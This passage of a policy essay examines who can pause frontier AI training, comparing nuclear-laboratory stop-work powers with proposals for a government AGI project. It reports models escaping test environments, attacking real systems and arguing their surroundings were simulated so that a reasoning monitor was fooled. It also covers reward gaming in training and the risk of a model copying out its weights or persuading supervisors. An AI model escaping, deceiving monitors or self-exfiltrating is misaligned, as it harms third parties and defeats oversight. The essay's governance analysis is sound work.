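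Anthropic began reviewing its cybersecurity test records on July 23, 2026, only after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and found three incidents the next, the earliest from April. The two affected organizations it had managed to reach had noticed nothing. The review covered about 141,000 test runs but missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic found in August.

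The laboratory rules depend on a person seeing the danger, as the technician sees the dripping water. When software does the work and nobody reads the record for months, another program may have to stop it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a program that watches for a model trying to escape its test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

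In later checks, Anthropic found that its live monitors reliably caught the behavior. But a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning afterward would have missed the incident that most worried the company. The model repeatedly claimed that its surroundings were simulated, and its reasoning led the monitor to the same conclusion.

The incidents also show why anyone who approves a restart needs to know the real cause. In July Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. By September it had concluded that the models were reckless and tended to explain away evidence that they were attacking real systems. An official who relied on the July explanation might have let testing resume as soon as someone closed the internet connection. Anthropic had restarted its tests by August 31, with better isolation and monitoring, before it published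 the full assessment.

An agency could close much of the legal gap by contract. The Energy Department and its contractors already agree in advance on binding conditions for hazardous operations. They could also agree, for example, that training must stop if a model passes a certain test of weapons knowledge, or that nobody may test an agent until an engineer has checked the network. The contracting officer could then act on a breach without proving imminent danger. The contract should say that these are safety requirements, because it is unclear whether they would count as such under the present clause.

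Choosing the thresholds would be harder. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that AI companies' safety frameworks often define thresholds vaguely. She recommends requiring engineers to report a capability well before it reaches the level that forces a pause, so managers have some warning.

### What does a pause leave behind?

Pausing a training run is technically simple. The software regularly saves the weights and whatever else it needs to continue, so engineers can stop the chips and later resume from the last saved copy. They lose only the work done after that copy was saved.

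They can also return to an earlier copy of the model. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practices tasks and earns rewards. The model had begun to game its rewards, for example by adding too many disclaimers to look honest. The company resumed from a copy saved before the model learned these habits, and changed the practice tasks.

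In one respect, an AI project is easier to stop than work in a plutonium building. Developers can go back to an earlier saved copy of a model, and the copy needs no cooling and does nothing until someone runs it. A nuclear operator can't return a plutonium solution to an earlier state. Making a nuclear process safe may mean moving material or keeping the cooling on, and a hasty step can make matters worse.

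Idle chips are expensive, though. If each chip costs $2 an hour, leaving 100,000 of them unused wastes $4.8 million a day, several times the daily loss that Los Alamos estimated for its plutonium building in 2013. But the operator can often use the chips for other work, such as testing the paused model or training a smaller one.

Anthropic has paused parts of its training for much longer than three days. After the July discoveries, it suspended the riskier reinforcement learning tasks for unreleased models for several weeks, and some were still suspended at the end of August. In April, it had frozen changes to its practice tasks for about a month and found problems with more than 10% of those tasks. A leading developer can therefore sustain long partial pauses. But the company itself chose what to pause and when to restart, and it never stopped training altogether.

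Before the April freeze, new practice tasks were arriving faster than Anthropic could check them. Its reviewers also sometimes dismissed real problems as false alarms. Similarly, the plutonium building at Los Alamos had too few criticality analysts, and managers there disputed violations.

Pausing a run does not stop copies already in use, and an agent that broke into another company's system may have left a program running there. To stop a dangerous model completely, someone would have to find every copy, switch off the services that use it and replace any passwords it had obtained.

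A pause is therefore most useful before anyone relies on the model. Even a pause then could be too late. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a sufficiently powerful model might copy its own weights to outside computers before training ends.

### A design for stopping a government training run

In her 2025 report, Hastings-Woodhouse asks how the United States could safely run a single, central project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work. She takes no position on whether the government should start one.

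Under her design, any member of a technical team, however junior, could have a training run halted immediately by contacting one designated person, who would not need anyone else's permission to stop it. Senior staff would take turns in this role. While on duty, they would have no contact with the model, in case it had become persuasive enough to talk them out of stopping it.

The employee would then have to justify the halt, for example by sending a written report to the project's internal audit and risk monitoring teams within an hour. If those teams found the threat credible, they would pass the report to the project's board and a senior official in the executive branch within several more hours. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. If nobody could settle the matter at a lower level, the board would decide whether to resume work.

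The President could also order an immediate halt, perhaps because a rival country was threatening to attack. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the data center cut off from outside networks for security, which rules out a remote switch. The President's order would therefore go through the same designated person.

The board would also vote at fixed checkpoints:

- before the main training begins
- after the main training, before further training to improve the model and add safety features
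- before anyone in the project uses the model for research or other work
- before the model gets access to more systems, data or computing power

At each checkpoint, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that it is safe to go on. The project could continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests the same rule for resuming after a pause. She thinks researchers may be able to train very advanced models before they can write convincing safety cases for them, so she expects the project to need pauses.

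The table compares her design with the main laboratory powers.

| Power | Who stops the work | For how long | Who restarts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory worker's right | Any worker who finds a serious hazard | No fixed limit | Laboratory management |
| Laboratory closure | Director | No fixed limit | Director |
| Federal safety order | Contracting officer | No fixed limit | Contracting officer |
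| Stop-work order | Contracting officer, with a superior's approval | 90 days, unless both sides extend it | Contracting officer, with the same approval; work also resumes if the order expires |
| AGI project: first halt | Any technical employee, through the designated person | About an hour without senior approval | Project managers, or the board if they cannot settle it |
| AGI project: longer pause | Increasingly senior officials, then the board | Until the board is satisfied | Board, by supermajority |
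| AGI project: President's order | President | No stated limit | Not stated |
| AGI project: checkpoint | Board, by withholding approval | Until the safety case succeeds | Board, by supermajority |

To halt work, an AGI project employee would need only to suspect an extreme and imminent risk, which could include a model trying to manipulate its supervisors, whereas the laboratory rules require a workplace hazard. To offset this lower threshold, the employee's halt would soon lapse unless someone more senior supported it.

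Hastings-Woodhouse worries that an employee could use a false safety concern to sabotage the project. She considers letting staff only request a pause, which the audit or risk team would have to review quickly. But a model might become uncontrollable within hours or even minutes. She calls this speculative but hard to rule out, so she thinks an immediate halt is more cautious.

Her choice seems right because a false alarm would be cheap. At the same assumed price of $2 an hour per chip, stopping 100,000 chips for an hour would cost $200,000, and the run could then resume from a saved copy. An employee who did this repeatedly would be easy to identify, and a saboteur could do far more damage by quietly copying the weights.

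The board is modeled partly on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, but Congress would give it the power to forbid training. Vacancies have weakened the Safety Board's influence over the weapons plants, but the plants keep operating. But if an AGI project could not pass a checkpoint without a vote, a President who left the board with too few members to vote would hold up the project. The President might then fill the seats faster or ask Congress to abolish the vote.

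### Where would the veto lie?

Hastings-Woodhouse assumes that the government is in charge. Other proposals for developing AGI differ in who could refuse to let the work continue.

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had predicted something similar that year in *The Project*. He expected a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The leading companies would merge their efforts more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The companies might formally remain contractors, as Boeing is, but the government would have the only real veto, through what he calls a "sane chain of command".

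A project of this kind would have no independent outsider who could refuse. The officials who wanted the model would also decide whether it was too dangerous to build, and secrecy would hide their decision from most people. Bostrom (2025) points out in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the original Manhattan Project, and that Harry Truman did not learn of it until he became President.

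*Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) argues that a secret military project would make the public distrust AI and could start a race that China might win. Martell, who was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, and Chessen prefer a public, civilian program like Apollo, but openness alone would not give anyone outside the government a veto.

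Aschenbrenner replies that courts, laws and elections have restrained the American military for centuries, while the special governance arrangements of AI companies "collapsed the first time they were tested". He is probably right that a chief executive should not have sole control of a decisive weapon. But he admits he is not confident that the government would run the project competently. His example of a hard decision is whether to delay the next training run by three months when the safety measurements are unclear and China seems to be catching up. A single chain of command would decide this quickly but might choose badly.

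The researchers Cheng and Katzke argued in 2024 that the government would more likely gain control gradually. It might first require reports, then place officials inside the companies, and later demand approval before large training runs. Under this approach, which they call soft nationalization, a company decides what to train until the government acquires the power to stop it. That power may be split among agencies.

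The main weakness of gradual control is that it is slow. In *The Project*, Aschenbrenner argues that regulation could not keep up with a crisis that changed every week. Bostrom also thinks writing and approving rules would take too long, and compares a fast-moving AI project to a military campaign, which depends on commanders' judgment. The government acted quickly when it made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026. But those models were already finished, and export controls would not obviously let an official stop a training run inside the United States.

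Bostrom prefers to leave AGI to one or more companies whose shares people and governments around the world could buy. The government would set safety rules and could halt development of more advanced models until they met its standards. A company could also refuse to build or sell something. He calls this a "kind of dual veto", because work would continue only if both the company and the government wanted it to.

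His paper also suggests giving several countries cryptographic keys to the data centers. The computers would keep running only while enough of those countries regularly sent a signed message. Shutting the centers down might take two-thirds of the countries, for example. This mechanism is meant to protect foreign investors if the United States tries to seize the company, but countries could presumably also use it to stop work they thought was unsafe.

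Two vetoes don't help if both holders want the work to continue. At Rocky Flats, the Energy Department and Rockwell both wanted plutonium parts, and production went on. Bostrom's model might strengthen this shared interest in continuing, because he wants political and economic leaders to own shares so that they will oppose confiscation. Those leaders would lose money from a long safety pause. If several companies were competing, one company's refusal would also do little, since another could build the product.

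In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that the United States, its allies and private companies share the cost of training the most advanced models. The United States would make the decisions. Its partners would expect to be informed and consulted, but would have no formal vote. If they disagreed strongly, they could leave, taking their money and perhaps their chipmaking equipment with them.

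A partner could not leave quickly enough to stop a training run already in progress. Leaving would matter more when the partners decided whether to pay for the next computer, a decision Belfield expects every one or two years. He considers giving allies votes but thinks this could cause gridlock or let them outvote the United States, so the allies would be paying for a project they could not stop. He also acknowledges that more partners could mean more spies, and ranks the partnership as less feasible than either a private or a purely national project.

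### How likely is a government-led project?

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, a 2025 study, gave numerical estimates on the question. Its organizers held a three-hour online workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. The experts had worked at places such as the Pentagon, the CIA, an Energy Department laboratory and two large AI companies.

The forecast was about the first AI system able to make research on AI algorithms ten times faster. Participants assumed that someone in the United States would build it by the end of 2035, and estimated the chance that it would come from a government-led project. A project counted as government-led if the government decided when to start and stop the training and acquired the finished model to use as it wished.

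On average, they put the chance at 34%, with a 90% interval of 11% to 61%. The policy experts averaged 40% and the forecasters 28%.

| Form of government-led project | Probability |
|---|---|
| Group of laboratories or companies led by the government | 14% |
| One private company under a voluntary contract | 9% |
| One government laboratory | 4% |
| Private project that the government takes over partway through | 4% |
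| One private company under legal compulsion | 3% |

The government laboratory category is the closest to a government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) project because it includes contractor-operated laboratories such as Lawrence Livermore. The government-led group could also include a GOCO project. Participants gave a 46% chance that the military or an intelligence agency would control the project if the government led it.

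Eleven people can't settle this question, and their interval is appropriately wide. The organizers had collected 35 earlier American innovations and found that the government led 78% of the most expensive projects but only 23% of past advances in AI. Participants saw these figures and discussed each other's reasoning, but mostly kept their original estimates.

The 34% also understates the chance that the government will be able to stop the crucial training run. A project would not count as government-led if the President could halt the company's training at any time but the government never acquired the model. For the question of who can stop the work, the right to halt training matters more than who gets the model.

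Since then, the government has become more involved in AI without meeting either test for a leading model. The Genesis Mission gives its researchers tools from AI companies, while early testing and export controls have mainly affected finished models. The Pentagon's plan to have companies train versions of their models on classified data comes closer, because a contract could let officials stop that training and keep the result. But the companies would already have built the original models.

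Developers' attitudes may be changing too. In August 2026 Anthropic called for a lawful, verifiable way for the whole industry to coordinate its pace "as soon as possible". Some of its senior leaders and many of its employees had signed a letter asking for more coordination. These events fit gradual control better than a new Manhattan Project, but none yet gives a federal official clear authority to pause a private training run.
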